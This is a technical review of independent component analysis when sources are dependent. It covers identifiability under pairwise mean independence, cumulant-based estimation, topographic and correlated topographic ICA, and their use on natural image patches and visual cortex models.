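If two Gaussian signals are switched off together half of the time, the resulting sources are not Gaussian, but their joint distribution is still spherical. Comon's condition that at most one source is Gaussian is therefore not enough to recover single directions when the sources can depend on each other.

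In the example with two random signs, a 45-degree rotation moves the nonzero points from (±√2, ±√2) to (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), so sources that were always active together are now never active together. Both descriptions are exactly pairwise mean independent. An analyst who assumes only this property therefore cannot tell whether the two signals accompany or exclude each other, even with more data or higher-order cumulants.

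The usual ICA score, the sum of the squared fourth cumulants of the outputs, does not distinguish the two descriptions either. The cumulants are −1 and −1 in the first description and 1 and 1 in the second, so the score is 2 in both.

When the shared scale multiplies **one Gaussian and one random sign**, the sources' fourth cumulants are 3 and −1, so only the true directions fit. At 45 degrees, for example, both entries that should be zero equal −1. The energy covariance is the same as in the other two cases, but the directions can now be identified because the sources have different distributions.

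Independent sources can also be ambiguous if the analyst assumes only pairwise mean independence. Two independent uniform sources, centered at zero with equal variance, fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond whose coordinates are dependent but still pairwise mean independent, because for any value of one coordinate the other is distributed symmetrically around zero. Ordinary ICA would choose the square because only its coordinates are independent. Both shapes satisfy the weaker assumption, so relaxing independence unnecessarily can lose directions that ICA would recover.

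### Three or more sources

Ribot and colleagues state the same conditions for any number of sources. Either at most one of the third cumulants is zero, or all fourth cumulants are distinct. Under the fourth-order condition, no two sources can have the same distribution after scaling to variance 1.

With three or more sources, however, these conditions are not exact. The proof splits a rotation into turns within separate planes and treats each plane as a pair of sources. But the planes may not contain any of the source axes, so the two-source calculation does not always apply.

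For example, suppose three sources each have a third cumulant of 1, that κ₁₂₃ = −1/2, and that all other third-order entries are zero. None of the third cumulants is zero, so the stated condition holds. The tensor corresponds to the polynomial

x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ − 3x₁x₂x₃,

which depends only on x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the length of the vector. Every rotation around the direction (1, 1, 1) therefore leaves the tensor unchanged, and it cannot identify the sources.

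The condition can also fail even though the directions are identifiable. With three coin flips where s₃ = s₁s₂, every third cumulant is zero except κ₁₂₃ = 1. The tensor's eigenvectors are the three axes and the four lines through opposite corners of a cube. No two of those four lines are perpendicular, and none is perpendicular to an axis, so the axes are the only three eigenvectors that are mutually perpendicular.

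There are exceptions at order four as well. Suppose the fourth cumulants are 1, 3 and 7/4, and the only other nonzero value, up to reordering of indices, is κ₂₂₃₃ = −2/3. The fourth cumulants are distinct, but (1, √3, 2), (1, √3, −2) and (−√3, 1, 0) form a second set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Full mean independence would rule out this second set, because the sums in Mesters and Zwiernik's condition are all different (1, 7/3 and 13/12).

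Uniqueness fails in this way only for special tensors, so these failures do not contradict the general theorem. But because of them, an analyst with many sources cannot confirm uniqueness just by comparing the individual cumulants.

From order five upwards, the conditions also involve off-diagonal entries. Ribot and colleagues calculated them for two sources up to order nine, where the polynomial has 752 terms. As of October 2025, they had no general formula and did not know which distributions are identifiable from cumulants of every order. An answer to the second question would be the counterpart of Comon's rule about Gaussian sources. They also left open the case where the number of sources differs from the number of observed variables.

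### Estimating the directions

The algorithm of Ribot and colleagues whitens the data, estimates the fourth-order cumulant tensor, and looks for the rotation that minimises

Σ κ(yᵢ, yⱼ, yⱼ, yⱼ)², summed over all i ≠ j.

The algorithm starts from a random orthogonal matrix and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the objective, keeping it orthogonal at each step. For ten sources, the sum has 90 terms. A method based on full independence would also penalise the other off-diagonal entries, including the energy correlations (i, i, j, j).

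Penalising real energy correlations can lead to the wrong directions. Rotation does not change the sum of the tensor's squared entries, so minimising the off-diagonal part is the same as maximising the sum of the outputs' squared fourth cumulants. If z₁ and z₂ in the shared-scale example have fourth moments of 2 and 1.5, then κ₁₁₁₁ = 1, κ₁₁₂₂ = 1 and κ₂₂₂₂ = 0. At the true directions, the sum of squared fourth cumulants is 1² + 0² = 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both outputs have a fourth cumulant of (1 + 0 + 6)/4 = 1.75, and the sum rises to 6.125.

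ICA based on this score would therefore fail to find the true directions even with unlimited data. Pairwise mean independence rules out the 45-degree turn because it requires the entries (1, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 1, 1) to be zero, and the turn would make them −0.25.

The slope of the ICA score is always zero at the true directions, because its first-order change there depends only on entries of the form (i, j, …, j), which are zero. But a zero slope can indicate a minimum as well as a maximum, and in this example even a small turn away from the true directions raises the score. The zero slope therefore does not justify Ribot and colleagues' inference that the true directions are local maxima for two sources.

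### Where ICA failed in simulations

Ribot and colleagues tested their algorithm on pairs of sources with increasing dependence. They formed each pair by adding an independent pair, spread over a square and weighted by 1 − α, to a dependent pair, spread over a diamond and weighted by α. The result is pairwise mean independent for every α but fully independent only at α = 0. They compared their algorithm with FastICA, JADE and a version of their own method that requires full independence, using 100 runs per setting and a million samples per run.

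The ICA methods found the true directions only when α was small. From α = 0.6 upward, they returned a different rotation, whose outputs were closer to independence than the true sources were. The new algorithm found the true directions at every α. At α = 0.6, the difference between the two fourth cumulants was 1.07 times the overall size of the off-diagonal entries, so ICA failed at about the point where these quantities were equal. With a million samples, sampling error is unlikely to explain the failure.

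Mesters and Zwiernik ran earlier simulations with two sources that shared a random scale and only 200 samples. They tried ten distributions for z and estimated the directions from the fourth-order pattern that allows energy correlations. They measured accuracy by the Amari error, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible for two sources. With their preferred weighting of the equations, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.30, compared with 0.28 to 0.67 for six ICA methods.

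These results are weaker evidence than they seem. In each test, both signals had the same distribution, so their fourth moments were equal and the condition for identifiability did not hold. In the Gaussian case, no method can recover the directions, and choosing a rotation at random would give an average error of 0.44. FastICA and JADE had exactly this error, but the new method had an error of 0.30. Since this lower error cannot come from finding the true directions, some of the method's advantage on the other distributions may also have another source.

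### The cost of more dimensions

The algorithm of Ribot and colleagues quickly becomes impractical as the number of sources grows. They tested it on sources whose absolute values, before rescaling, summed to at most 1, so a large value of one source left less room for the others. They gave the sources different distributions to keep their fourth cumulants distinct. With a million samples and 25 random starts, the algorithm failed to recover the true directions when there were five or more sources.

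It needed roughly 10ⁿ⁻² starts for n sources, or about 10 for three sources and 1,000 for five. If the trend continued, ten sources would need about 100 million.

Ribot and colleagues attribute this growth to the increasing complexity of the optimisation problem. They minimise a polynomial of degree eight in the entries of the rotation matrix. Each run only moves downhill, so it can stop at a local minimum that is not the solution. Going from four sources to five raises the number of rotation angles from six to ten, and a random start becomes less likely to lead to the right minimum. They observed the tenfold rate in these simulations and did not prove that it holds for every distribution or algorithm.

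The ICA methods came closer to the true solution as the number of sources grew. Ribot and colleagues suggest that, for this family of distributions, the nearest independent model approaches the true one in higher dimensions. With more sources, the weaker assumption may therefore offer less advantage, and estimation under it becomes harder.

Sample size was a smaller obstacle. With 10,000 starts and enough data, the error fell in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, so quadrupling the data halved the error. The rate was the same in every dimension tested. The only application to real data, an EEG recording, used just five dimensions and 50 starts.

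## What does topographic ICA add, and how unique is its ordering?

Pairwise mean independence allows any two sources to have correlated energies, but it does not specify which pairs do. Topographic ICA specifies this by arranging the sources on a grid, usually a ring or a two-dimensional sheet, where nearby sources have correlated energies.

Older topographic maps, such as Kohonen's self-organising map, place two vectors side by side when the Euclidean distance between them is small. This does not work for whitened sources, whose directions are all perpendicular and therefore equally far apart. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that energy correlations can order even these directions, because the correlations differ from pair to pair.

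### From hidden activities to data

The model generates data in four steps:

1. Each grid position k has a hidden variable uₖ, which is never negative. These variables are independent of one another.
2. The scale of source i is σᵢ = φ(Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ), where φ is a fixed function. The neighbourhood function h(i, k) is a fixed table of weights, which are large when positions i and k are close.
3. The source is sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ. The signals zᵢ have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent of one another and of the hidden variables.
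4. The mixing matrix turns the sources into the data, x = As.

The simplest neighbourhood function equals 1 when two positions are at most m steps apart and 0 otherwise. For example, in a ring of 20 sources with m = 1, φ(y) = √y and each uₖ exponentially distributed with mean 1/3, the variance of source i is σᵢ² = uᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁, which averages 1. Adjacent sources share two of their three hidden variables, and sources two steps apart share one. Sources farther apart share none, so they are exactly independent.

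Because the signals zᵢ are independent, the covariance of sᵢ² and sⱼ² equals the covariance of σᵢ² and σⱼ². In the example, each shared hidden variable contributes its variance of 1/9 to this covariance, which is therefore 2/9 for adjacent sources, 1/9 for sources two steps apart and 0 for sources farther apart.

Hyvärinen and colleagues conjectured that neighbours have positively correlated energies for other increasing functions φ too. The covariance is at least never negative, because by a standard inequality two increasing functions of the same independent variables cannot have a negative covariance. The model therefore cannot describe sources with negatively correlated energies, such as the four-point pair in which one source is active only when the other is silent.

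### A likelihood built from local energies

The exact likelihood is an integral over all the hidden variables and has no closed form. To simplify it, Hyvärinen and colleagues choose Gaussian signals zᵢ and φ(y) = 1/√y. With this φ, a large uₖ lowers the variance of the sources around position k instead of raising it.

For given hidden variables, source i is then Gaussian with variance 1/Pᵢ, where Pᵢ = Σₖ h(i, k)uₖ. The joint density of the sources is proportional to

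√(P₁ · … · Pₙ) · exp(−½ Σᵢ Pᵢsᵢ²).

Collecting the terms in the exponent that contain uₖ gives −½ Σₖ uₖqₖ, where

qₖ = Σᵢ h(i, k)sᵢ²

is the local energy around position k. Each hidden variable now multiplies only its own local energy, but the square root still ties the hidden variables together. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore approximate Pᵢ under the root by its single term h(i, i)uᵢ. The omitted terms are never negative, so the result is a lower bound on the density. The integral then splits into n separate integrals, each of which depends on one local energy, and the logarithm of the density becomes

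G(q₁) + … + G(qₙ) + constant.

The function G depends on the distribution of the hidden variables. If these variables are squares of standard Gaussians, then G(q) = −log(1 + q), ignoring constants. Hyvärinen and colleagues mostly used G(q) = −√(ε + q), with a small ε to prevent numerical problems. They expected the exact form to matter little as long as G is convex and the sources are sparse.

The approximate density does not integrate to 1. This does not matter while h is fixed, because the missing constant does not depend on the unmixing matrix W, but it becomes a problem when h has to be estimated.

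A ring of six sources shows how this objective depends on the order. Suppose each neighbourhood contains three adjacent sources and, in one sample, two sources equal 1 and the rest are 0. If the two active sources are adjacent, the six local energies are 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and their square roots sum to 4.83. The sum is 5.41 if they are two steps apart and 6 if they are on opposite sides. With G(q) = −√q, the likelihood is therefore highest when sources that are active together are neighbours. In ordinary ICA with a sparse density, the corresponding sum of absolute values is 2 in every arrangement.

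To estimate the model, one whitens the data and repeatedly changes each row wᵢ of W, written as a column vector, in the direction

E[x(wᵢᵀx)rᵢ], with rᵢ = Σₖ h(i, k)g(qₖ).

Here g is the derivative of G, and the local energies come from the current outputs wⱼᵀx. After each step, replacing W with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W makes its rows orthogonal again.

The update differs from a gradient step in ordinary ICA only in that rᵢ depends on the whole neighbourhood. If G(q) = −√q, then g(q) = −1/(2√q), so a local energy of 1 contributes −1/2 to rᵢ and a local energy of 9 contributes only −1/6. The update therefore reduces responses strongly in a quiet neighbourhood and less in an active one.

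### Separate and overlapping neighbourhoods

If h(i, j) is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, every source has its own hidden variable and the model is ordinary ICA. If h(i, j) is 1 for sources in the same group and 0 for sources in different groups, the model is independent subspace analysis. All members of a group then have the same local energy, which is the group's squared norm. For groups of equal size, the objective is the spherical likelihood of Hyvärinen and Hoyer, except that it counts each group once per member.

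In the subspace case, the members of a group also share one scale, so if the signals are Gaussian, the data cannot determine the individual directions within the group.

Hyvärinen and colleagues describe the general topographic model as a set of completely overlapping subspaces, one centred on each source. This overlap can make single directions recoverable, because no two sources on the ring belong to exactly the same neighbourhoods.

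### Are the directions unique?

Topographic sources are variance-dependent, so they are pairwise mean independent. Ribot and colleagues use topographic ICA as an example of a model that their identifiability theorem covers, provided the sources are sufficiently general. The standard model on a ring does not meet this condition. All its hidden variables have the same distribution, all its signals have the same distribution, and every position has the same kind of neighbourhood. All fourth cumulants are therefore equal, but the order-four condition requires them to differ.

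Pairwise mean independence allows wrong directions here. For any two positions on a ring, some reflection of the ring exchanges them, so (sᵢ, sⱼ) has the same distribution as (sⱼ, sᵢ). Because the signals are Gaussian, reversing the sign of either source also leaves this distribution unchanged. Exchanging the two sources and reversing both signs reverses sᵢ + sⱼ but leaves sᵢ − sⱼ unchanged. Given the difference, the sum is therefore distributed symmetrically about zero, so its expected value is zero. The same argument works with the sum and difference exchanged. Rotating any pair by 45 degrees thus produces sources that are also pairwise mean independent, so higher-order cumulants cannot rule out the rotation under this assumption alone.

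A small rotation does violate the assumption. Rotating by a small angle θ changes the entry (i, i, i, j) of the cumulant tensor from 0 to about 3θ(v − c), up to sign, where v is the variance of σᵢ² and c is its covariance with σⱼ². This is nonzero unless σᵢ² and σⱼ² are always equal, as they are inside a subspace. The wrong solutions on a ring are therefore isolated, whereas a subspace model has a continuous range of them.

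An objective that rewards sparse outputs can still select the true pair. Each source has a kurtosis (fourth cumulant) of 3v, while a 45-degree rotation gives both outputs a kurtosis of 1.5(v + c), which is lower when c < v. In the ring of 20 with Gaussian signals, v = 1/3, so every true source has a kurtosis of 1.

| Steps between the two sources | Energy covariance c | Kurtosis after a 45-degree turn |
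|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/9 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.67 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 0.50 |

The usual ICA score, the sum of the squared fourth cumulants, is therefore highest for the true pair at every distance. In the previous section's example, it was highest after a 45-degree turn. There the energy covariance was as large as the larger of the two fourth cumulants, whereas on this ring it cannot exceed a third of the kurtosis. The table shows that the true pair's margin is smallest for adjacent sources, so sampling error is most likely to confuse those.

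Energy correlation alone would favour the wrong pair, because rotating two adjacent sources by 45 degrees raises their energy covariance from 2/9 to 7/18. The topographic objective avoids this error because it sums squares within each neighbourhood. Rotating a pair does not change sᵢ² + sⱼ², so the sum for any neighbourhood that contains both sources stays the same.

The turn can affect only neighbourhoods that contain exactly one of the sources. For adjacent sources, there are always two such neighbourhoods, whatever their width. With G(q) = q², one of the functions Hyvärinen and colleagues considered, the turn lowers the expected objective by 7/9 in the example.

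These calculations cover only rotations within one pair of sources, so they do not show that the true directions have the highest likelihood among all rotations of 20 sources.

### Is the order unique?

Suppose an analyst has the correct directions and knows the exact distribution. In the ring of 20, each source has an energy covariance of 2/9 with exactly two others, which must be its neighbours. Linking each source to these two reconstructs the ring. Any source can come first and the ring can run in either direction, so 20 · 2 = 40 of the 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) possible orderings fit equally well.

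More generally, the orderings that remain are the ones that leave the set of neighbourhoods unchanged. Their number depends on the grid and on the width of the neighbourhoods:

- **A line with two ends** can only be reversed, which leaves 2 orderings.
- **A 10 × 10 sheet with opposite edges joined**, using small square neighbourhoods, has 100 shifts and 8 rotations and reflections, which leaves 800 orderings.
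- **Ten separate pairs** can change places, and so can the members of each pair. This leaves 2¹⁰ · 10!, or about 3.7 billion orderings.
- **A ring of 20 with neighbourhoods of 19** leaves all 20! orderings. Each neighbourhood omits just one source, so every source has the same relation to every other.

This argument from the model is not a proof for the full estimation problem, in which the directions are also unknown. Hyvärinen and colleagues state no uniqueness theorem for the order, and a literature search found no later one.

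The argument also assumes that the analyst has chosen the correct grid. If the real dependences form a tree or a few separate clusters, the algorithm still returns a ring, and some neighbours on it may be unrelated. A source independent of all the others can end up anywhere on the ring.

### Testing the approximation

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested the approximate likelihood on artificial data from a ring of 20 sources. They used the absolute values of Gaussian variables as hidden variables and mixed the sources with a random matrix. The neighbourhood weights fell off smoothly with distance, and they gave the algorithm the same weights they had used to generate the data.

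The product of the estimated unmixing matrix and the true mixing matrix was a permutation matrix, apart from signs, so the algorithm had recovered every direction. True neighbours also remained neighbours all the way around the ring. Hyvärinen and colleagues reported equivalent results from several random starting points and similar ones with three choices of G, but gave no error figures or success rates.

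Hyvärinen and colleagues then gave the algorithm neighbourhoods of the wrong width. When these were too narrow, it ordered the sources correctly within small patches but not around the whole ring. When they were somewhat wider than the true ones, the search worked better than with the correct width, which surprised the researchers.

One possible explanation is that correcting a patchy order requires moving whole patches past each other. With narrow neighbourhoods, the objective may not improve until a patch reaches its place, whereas with wider ones it can improve at the intermediate steps. But neighbourhoods that contain nearly every source carry no information about order, so widening them helps only up to a point.

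### Neighbours that are linearly correlated

Topographic ICA assumes that the sources are uncorrelated. Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2013), in *Correlated topographic analysis*, allow neighbours to be linearly correlated as well. They keep the form sᵢ = σᵢzᵢ but let neighbouring Gaussian signals zᵢ and zⱼ be correlated. If these signals have variance 1, the covariance of the energies is

cov(σᵢ², σⱼ²) + 2E[σᵢ²σⱼ²] · cov(zᵢ, zⱼ)²,

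so linear correlation adds to the energy correlation.

After approximations similar to those of topographic ICA, they obtain a density on a ring that is proportional to the product over i of

exp(−a|sᵢ| − b√(sᵢ² + sᵢ₊₁² + 2ρsᵢsᵢ₊₁)).

Setting b = 0 gives ordinary ICA with a sparse density. Setting a = 0 and ρ = 0 gives topographic ICA with neighbourhoods of two. For correlated topographic analysis, they set a = b = 1 and ρ = −1, which simplifies the density to

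exp(−|sᵢ| − |sᵢ − sᵢ₊₁|).

The last term is larger when neighbouring sources have similar values. It is 0 if both sources equal 1 and −2 if they equal 1 and −1, whereas the topographic objective is the same in both cases. The order and the signs therefore affect each other in the correlated model. For 20 sources, topographic ICA allows 2²⁰ choices of signs because the sign of every source is arbitrary. The correlated model allows only two, because its density stays the same only if all the signs change together.

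Sasaki and colleagues found that a gradient search from a random starting point left the sources in an almost random order. When they started the search at the true solution, it stayed close to it and reached a better value of the objective. The search had therefore been stuck at a local optimum, and they replaced it with three steps:

1. Run ordinary ICA.
2. Keep the resulting components but rearrange them and change their signs so that neighbours have similar values.
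3. Starting from this arrangement, optimise the full objective.

Sasaki and colleagues' method does not guarantee that the arrangement from step 2 is optimal, although they call it that. Finding the best ring is a travelling-salesman problem, where the goal is the shortest closed tour through all the components. An exact method must track which components each partial tour has already used. Their method stores only the best partial tour for each end point, so it can discard the beginning of the best complete tour. Storing so few tours means that its running time grows only with the cube of the number of components.

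A simulation compared correlated topographic analysis with ICA and topographic ICA on 20 artificial sources, using 30,000 samples and 100 trials for each kind of dependence. Topographic ICA was given a rearranging step similar to the one in correlated topographic analysis. Only correlated topographic analysis recovered the order in all three cases, where neighbours had energy correlations, linear correlations or both. Topographic ICA failed when the correlations were only linear, because the energy correlation between neighbours then averaged 0.02.

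When the true sources were uncorrelated, correlated topographic analysis estimated their directions less accurately than the other two methods did. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its objective, which always assumes linear correlation and so forces the outputs to be correlated even when the sources are not. When the sources were linearly correlated, the method was about as accurate as the other two or better.

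They also applied the method to words. For each of 200,000 frequent words in English Wikipedia articles, they counted how often each of 1,000 context words occurred within two words of it. They reduced these counts to 60 dimensions and estimated 60 components arranged on a ring. One stretch of the ring went from units of time through words such as "few" and "several" to numbers, and another went from journalism through comics to music.

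Sasaki and colleagues checked such patterns by using WordNet, a database of word meanings, to measure the similarity of words in adjacent components. They ran their method nine times. In the run with the best objective, adjacent components were more similar than in the best run of topographic ICA, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). In the run with the worst objective, it was not significant (p = 0.162). Words within a single component were about equally similar under both methods, so any advantage was in how the components were ordered.

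### Learning the neighbourhoods from data

A fixed neighbourhood function can be wrong, and the results for uncorrelated sources show that a wrong assumption can harm the directions as well as the order. Sasaki replaced the ring with a matrix of weights mᵢⱼ that the algorithm learns, an idea that first appeared in a 2014 conference paper. The approximate density of the sources is proportional to

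exp(−Σᵢ mᵢᵢ|sᵢ| − Σ mᵢⱼ|sᵢ − sⱼ|),

where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. If mᵢⱼ = 0, sources i and j are independent given all the others. Correlated topographic analysis is the special case in which mᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours on a ring and 0 for all other pairs.

The density's normalising constant now depends on the weights, so maximising the likelihood would require computing it. Sasaki avoided this by using score matching, which fits the slopes of the log-density, and the constant does not affect those slopes. For a fixed unmixing matrix, finding the weights becomes a quadratic problem with linear constraints, which standard software can solve. The algorithm starts from an ICA solution, then alternately updates the weights and the unmixing matrix.

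Some weights between sources grew so large that two estimated sources became almost identical, so Sasaki had to constrain each mᵢᵢ to be at least as large as the sum of the other weights for source i.

Sasaki tested the method on ten sources with 20,000 samples, using 100 artificial datasets of each kind. When all the sources were independent, the method recovered the directions about as well as ICA, while correlated topographic analysis did much worse. When three of the sources depended on one another, the method was more accurate than either ICA or correlated topographic analysis, and in the example shown, the group of three was clear from its weights. In a separate example with two sources whose true correlation was 0.499, the outputs had a correlation of 0.01 with ICA and 0.472 with the new method.

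These tests used data from the same family of models. The weights cannot be negative, so they describe only positive dependence. Reversing the sign of a source can turn some negative correlations into positive ones, but if three sources are all negatively correlated with one another, every choice of signs leaves at least one negative correlation.

Other models learn which components have correlated energies, but don't allow linear correlations. Sasaki cites two-layer models by Karklin and Lewicki (2005) and by Osindero, Welling and Hinton (2006), in which the second layer describes how the components in the first depend on one another. Hyvärinen notes that his 2010 two-layer model with Köster learns the weights of both layers and includes ICA and its earlier extensions as special cases.

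Allowing linear correlation makes the directions harder to identify, because whitening no longer reduces the mixing matrix to a rotation. With 20 sources, a rotation has 190 free parameters, while a general mixing matrix has 380 even after the scale of each source is fixed. The extra 190 parameters also have to be estimated using the assumed density, so the result depends more on that density being right. Xu and colleagues state that no model yet identifies single components under arbitrary dependence and arbitrary linear mixing without extra information, such as time order, interventions or the several datasets that their method uses.

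When the algorithm learns the weights, the sources no longer have a fixed grid to order them. An analyst can number the sources in any order and rearrange the weights to match, so all n! orderings describe the same model. The data can at most determine which sources depend on each other and how strongly. To display these dependencies, Sasaki used multidimensional scaling, which places strongly linked sources close together. A two-dimensional plot usually cannot represent every link accurately, so the weights are more reliable than the positions for judging whether two sources are related.

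## What did these models find in natural images and brain recordings?

Nobody knows the true sources of a photograph or a brain recording, so researchers can't compare the estimated directions with the true ones as they can in a simulation. They look instead for indirect evidence, such as whether the components resemble something familiar or recur when the algorithm starts from a different point.

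### Simple and complex cells

The results for images are usually compared with cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. A simple cell responds to an edge or stripe of one orientation at one place. A linear filter, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, describes its response fairly well. The weights resemble a Gabor function, a striped wave that fades with distance from its centre.

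The phase of the wave is the position of its light and dark stripes. If a matching striped pattern moves by a quarter of a cycle, its stripes no longer line up with those of the filter, and the filter's response falls to zero. A complex cell also prefers one orientation, but it responds at every phase, so small shifts change its response little.

The classical energy model of a complex cell uses two Gabor filters a quarter of a cycle apart. A striped pattern with contrast c and phase φ produces responses of c cos φ and c sin φ. Their squares add up to c², which does not depend on the phase.

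Ordinary ICA of image patches yields filters like those of simple cells. Hoyer and Hyvärinen note in *Independent Component Analysis and its Extensions as Models of Natural Image Statistics* that several research groups obtained features confined to a small area and a narrow range of stripe widths. The subspace experiment tested whether a model with dependent sources would also produce something like complex cells.

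### Subspaces in image patches

Hyvärinen and Hoyer sampled patches of 16 × 16 pixels at random from black-and-white photographs of animals, meadows and forests. They subtracted each patch's average brightness, reduced the 256 pixel values to 160 dimensions with principal component analysis and whitened the result. They then fitted 40 four-dimensional subspaces, using the spherical likelihood that favours sparse norms.

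The four features in a subspace had about the same orientation and stripe width and lay close together in the patch, but their phases differed considerably. The norm of a patch's projection onto the subspace therefore responded to an edge of the right orientation almost regardless of its phase, as a complex cell does. The norm was also much more tolerant of shifts with four-dimensional subspaces than with two-dimensional ones.

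A short calculation shows why maximizing the likelihood groups these filters, even though phase does not appear in it. Suppose a patch contains only one striped pattern, and two filters a quarter of a cycle apart match it. If both filters are in the same group, that group has norm c and the others have norm 0. If they are in different groups, the norms are c|cos φ| and c|sin φ|, and their sum averages 4c/π, or about 1.27c, over all phases φ. The likelihood is higher when the sum of norms is smaller, so maximizing it puts the two filters together.

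Earlier methods by Kohonen and Földiák had learned similar invariances from smoothly changing image sequences. Hyvärinen and Hoyer used separate patches in no particular order, so still images must contain enough information to learn such invariances.

The images determined which features belonged together, but Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose the group size and gave every group the same spherical density. The algorithm would have returned 40 groups of four from any data of this dimension, so the experiment does not show that images consist of four-dimensional parts.

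### Maps of image features

Hyvärinen and colleagues applied topographic ICA to 50,000 image patches prepared in the same way. They arranged the 160 components on a two-dimensional grid with opposite edges joined, which avoids special cases at the borders. They chose two dimensions because the map is then easy to display, and did not determine how many dimensions a map for natural images should have.

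The components again resembled Gabor functions, but their arrangement depended on the size of the neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Result |
|---|---|
| A component and its four direct neighbours | Weak order, close to ordinary ICA |
| 3 × 3 square | Ordered by location and orientation, with stripe width an important factor |
| 5 × 5 square | Ordered by orientation and location, with little influence from stripe width, and more elongated features |

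The 5 × 5 map, from the same kind of data, does not support the idea that stripe width is a basic principle of organisation in images. An analyst who looked only at the 3 × 3 map might conclude that it is.

The choice of the function G mattered more than in the simulations. The logarithm and the square root gave essentially identical maps, but G(q) = q² gave unsatisfactory ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues had expected this, because q² is related to kurtosis, which works poorly on image data.

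On both the 3 × 3 and the 5 × 5 map, neighbours tended to share an orientation but differ in phase, so a neighbourhood should behave like a complex cell. The first test of this prediction was unsatisfactory, probably because 160 components were too few to change smoothly with position. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, reducing the data to 625 dimensions and arranging the components on a 25 × 25 grid with 5 × 5 neighbourhoods.

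They found the Gabor pattern that produced the strongest response in each filter and each neighbourhood, then varied one property of the pattern at a time. They measured the absolute response of each filter and the local energy of each neighbourhood.

When the phase varied, a neighbourhood's weakest response was usually at least half of its strongest, which was not true of single filters. Neighbourhoods also tolerated larger shifts in position. They were about as selective for orientation as the filters were, but this comparison somewhat favours the neighbourhoods, because local energy is a sum of squares and squaring a response makes it fall off faster away from its peak. Squaring works against the neighbourhoods in the comparisons of phase and position, so their greater tolerance there is convincing.

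The components were almost as independent with the topographic order as without it. In the 3 × 3 experiment, Hyvärinen and colleagues estimated the total dependence among the components indirectly, from how far each component was from Gaussian. This measure differed by about 2% between topographic and ordinary ICA, compared with about 50% between ordinary ICA and principal component analysis. They also estimated the mutual information of 100 pairs of components, which was about 30% lower for both kinds of ICA than for principal components, with no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of ICA.

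### Correlations that do not reach zero

Under the model, two components on the 3 × 3 map that are three or more steps apart in either direction should have uncorrelated energies, because they share no neighbourhood. Hyvärinen and colleagues found that the correlations fell with distance but levelled off above zero.

Hyvärinen and colleagues concluded that image data do not follow the model exactly, and thought the correlations would probably reach zero in a much larger window. One possible cause of the remaining correlations is contrast shared by the whole patch. For example, every component is weak in a patch of clear sky, and many are strong in a patch of sunlit grass.

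A shared contrast can be added to the earlier example of a ring of 20 sources, where the energy covariance was 2/9 for adjacent sources, 1/9 at two steps and 0 beyond. Suppose a random contrast c, independent of everything else, multiplies all the sources, and c² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. Then E[c⁴] = 1.25, and the covariances become

- 1.25 · (1 + 2/9) − 1 = 0.53 for adjacent sources,
- 1.25 · (1 + 1/9) − 1 = 0.39 for sources two steps apart,
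- 1.25 − 1 = 0.25 for all others.

The images show this pattern, a decline followed by a constant level. The explanation is also compatible with the expectation about larger windows, since distant parts of a large scene are less likely to have the same contrast. It also fits Eichhorn and colleagues' finding that a spherical distribution described patches better than ICA, because one random scale applied to many independent Gaussians produces a spherical distribution.

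Shared contrast breaks the main assumption of the subspace model, because it leaves no two of the 40 groups independent. It does not by itself rule out recovering single directions in the topographic model, because the sources there remain variance-dependent.

Hyvärinen and colleagues also looked for a distribution of the hidden variables that would reproduce the histogram of a typical component. A very sparse, heavy-tailed distribution with two adjustable parameters fit very well. This supports the model's account of single components but provides little evidence about the neighbourhoods, because many models of dependence could produce the same histogram.

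### Is the map a map of the cortex?

Cells in the visual cortex also form maps, in which nearby cells often prefer similar orientations. Hyvärinen and Hoyer proposed that a single principle, strong higher-order correlation between neighbouring cells, could explain both this arrangement and the properties of complex cells.

Martinez-Garcia, Martinez and Malo (2017), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis reveals random scrambling of orientation in visual space*, dispute the comparison with cortical maps. In the cortical maps they describe, moving across the cortex corresponds to moving across the image. They therefore placed the features from topographic ICA at their positions in the image instead of on the grid. The preferred orientations, which had formed orderly clusters on the grid, were then scattered at random.

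This objection concerns the biological interpretation, because the grid can represent energy correlations well without matching the layout of the cortex.

### Amplitude and phase

The norm of a subspace indicates how strongly an edge is present but discards its phase. In *Learning Transformational Invariants from Natural Movies*, Cadieu and Olshausen kept both the strength and the phase. They started from Zetzsche's observation that the coefficients of neighbouring image features often have a circular joint distribution sharply peaked at zero. Such a pair of coefficients is easier to describe by its distance from the origin, the amplitude a, and its angle, the phase φ.

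Their model writes each frame of a film as

frame(t) = Σᵢ aᵢ(t)[cos φᵢ(t) · bᵢ + sin φᵢ(t) · cᵢ] + noise,

where bᵢ and cᵢ are two image features that span a plane. Training penalises large amplitudes and sudden changes in amplitude, but no phase is preferred over another. The smoothness penalty reflects a second observation, by Hyvärinen and others, that a coefficient in a film behaves like a slowly changing strength multiplied by a fast signal. This is the form σᵢ(t)zᵢ(t) of a variance-dependent source.

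Cadieu and Olshausen trained 400 such pairs on 20 × 20 pixel patches from films of animals in grassland. The features became Gabor-like, and the two members of each pair were roughly a quarter of a cycle apart. The amplitude controlled whether an edge was present, and the phase was related to its position.

For example, suppose the coefficients of one pair change from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41) and then to (0, 2). Viewed separately, the first coefficient appears to fade out and the second to fade in. In the new coordinates, the amplitude stays at 2 while the phase rises steadily from 0 to 90 degrees, which describes one edge moving by a quarter of a cycle. If the stripes repeat every eight pixels, the edge has moved two pixels.

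Because of the block ambiguity, the choice of axes inside each plane is arbitrary. Rotating the axes adds the same constant to every phase, and reflecting them reverses the direction in which phases increase. The absolute phase therefore depends on the choice of axes, but the amplitude and the size of a change in phase do not.

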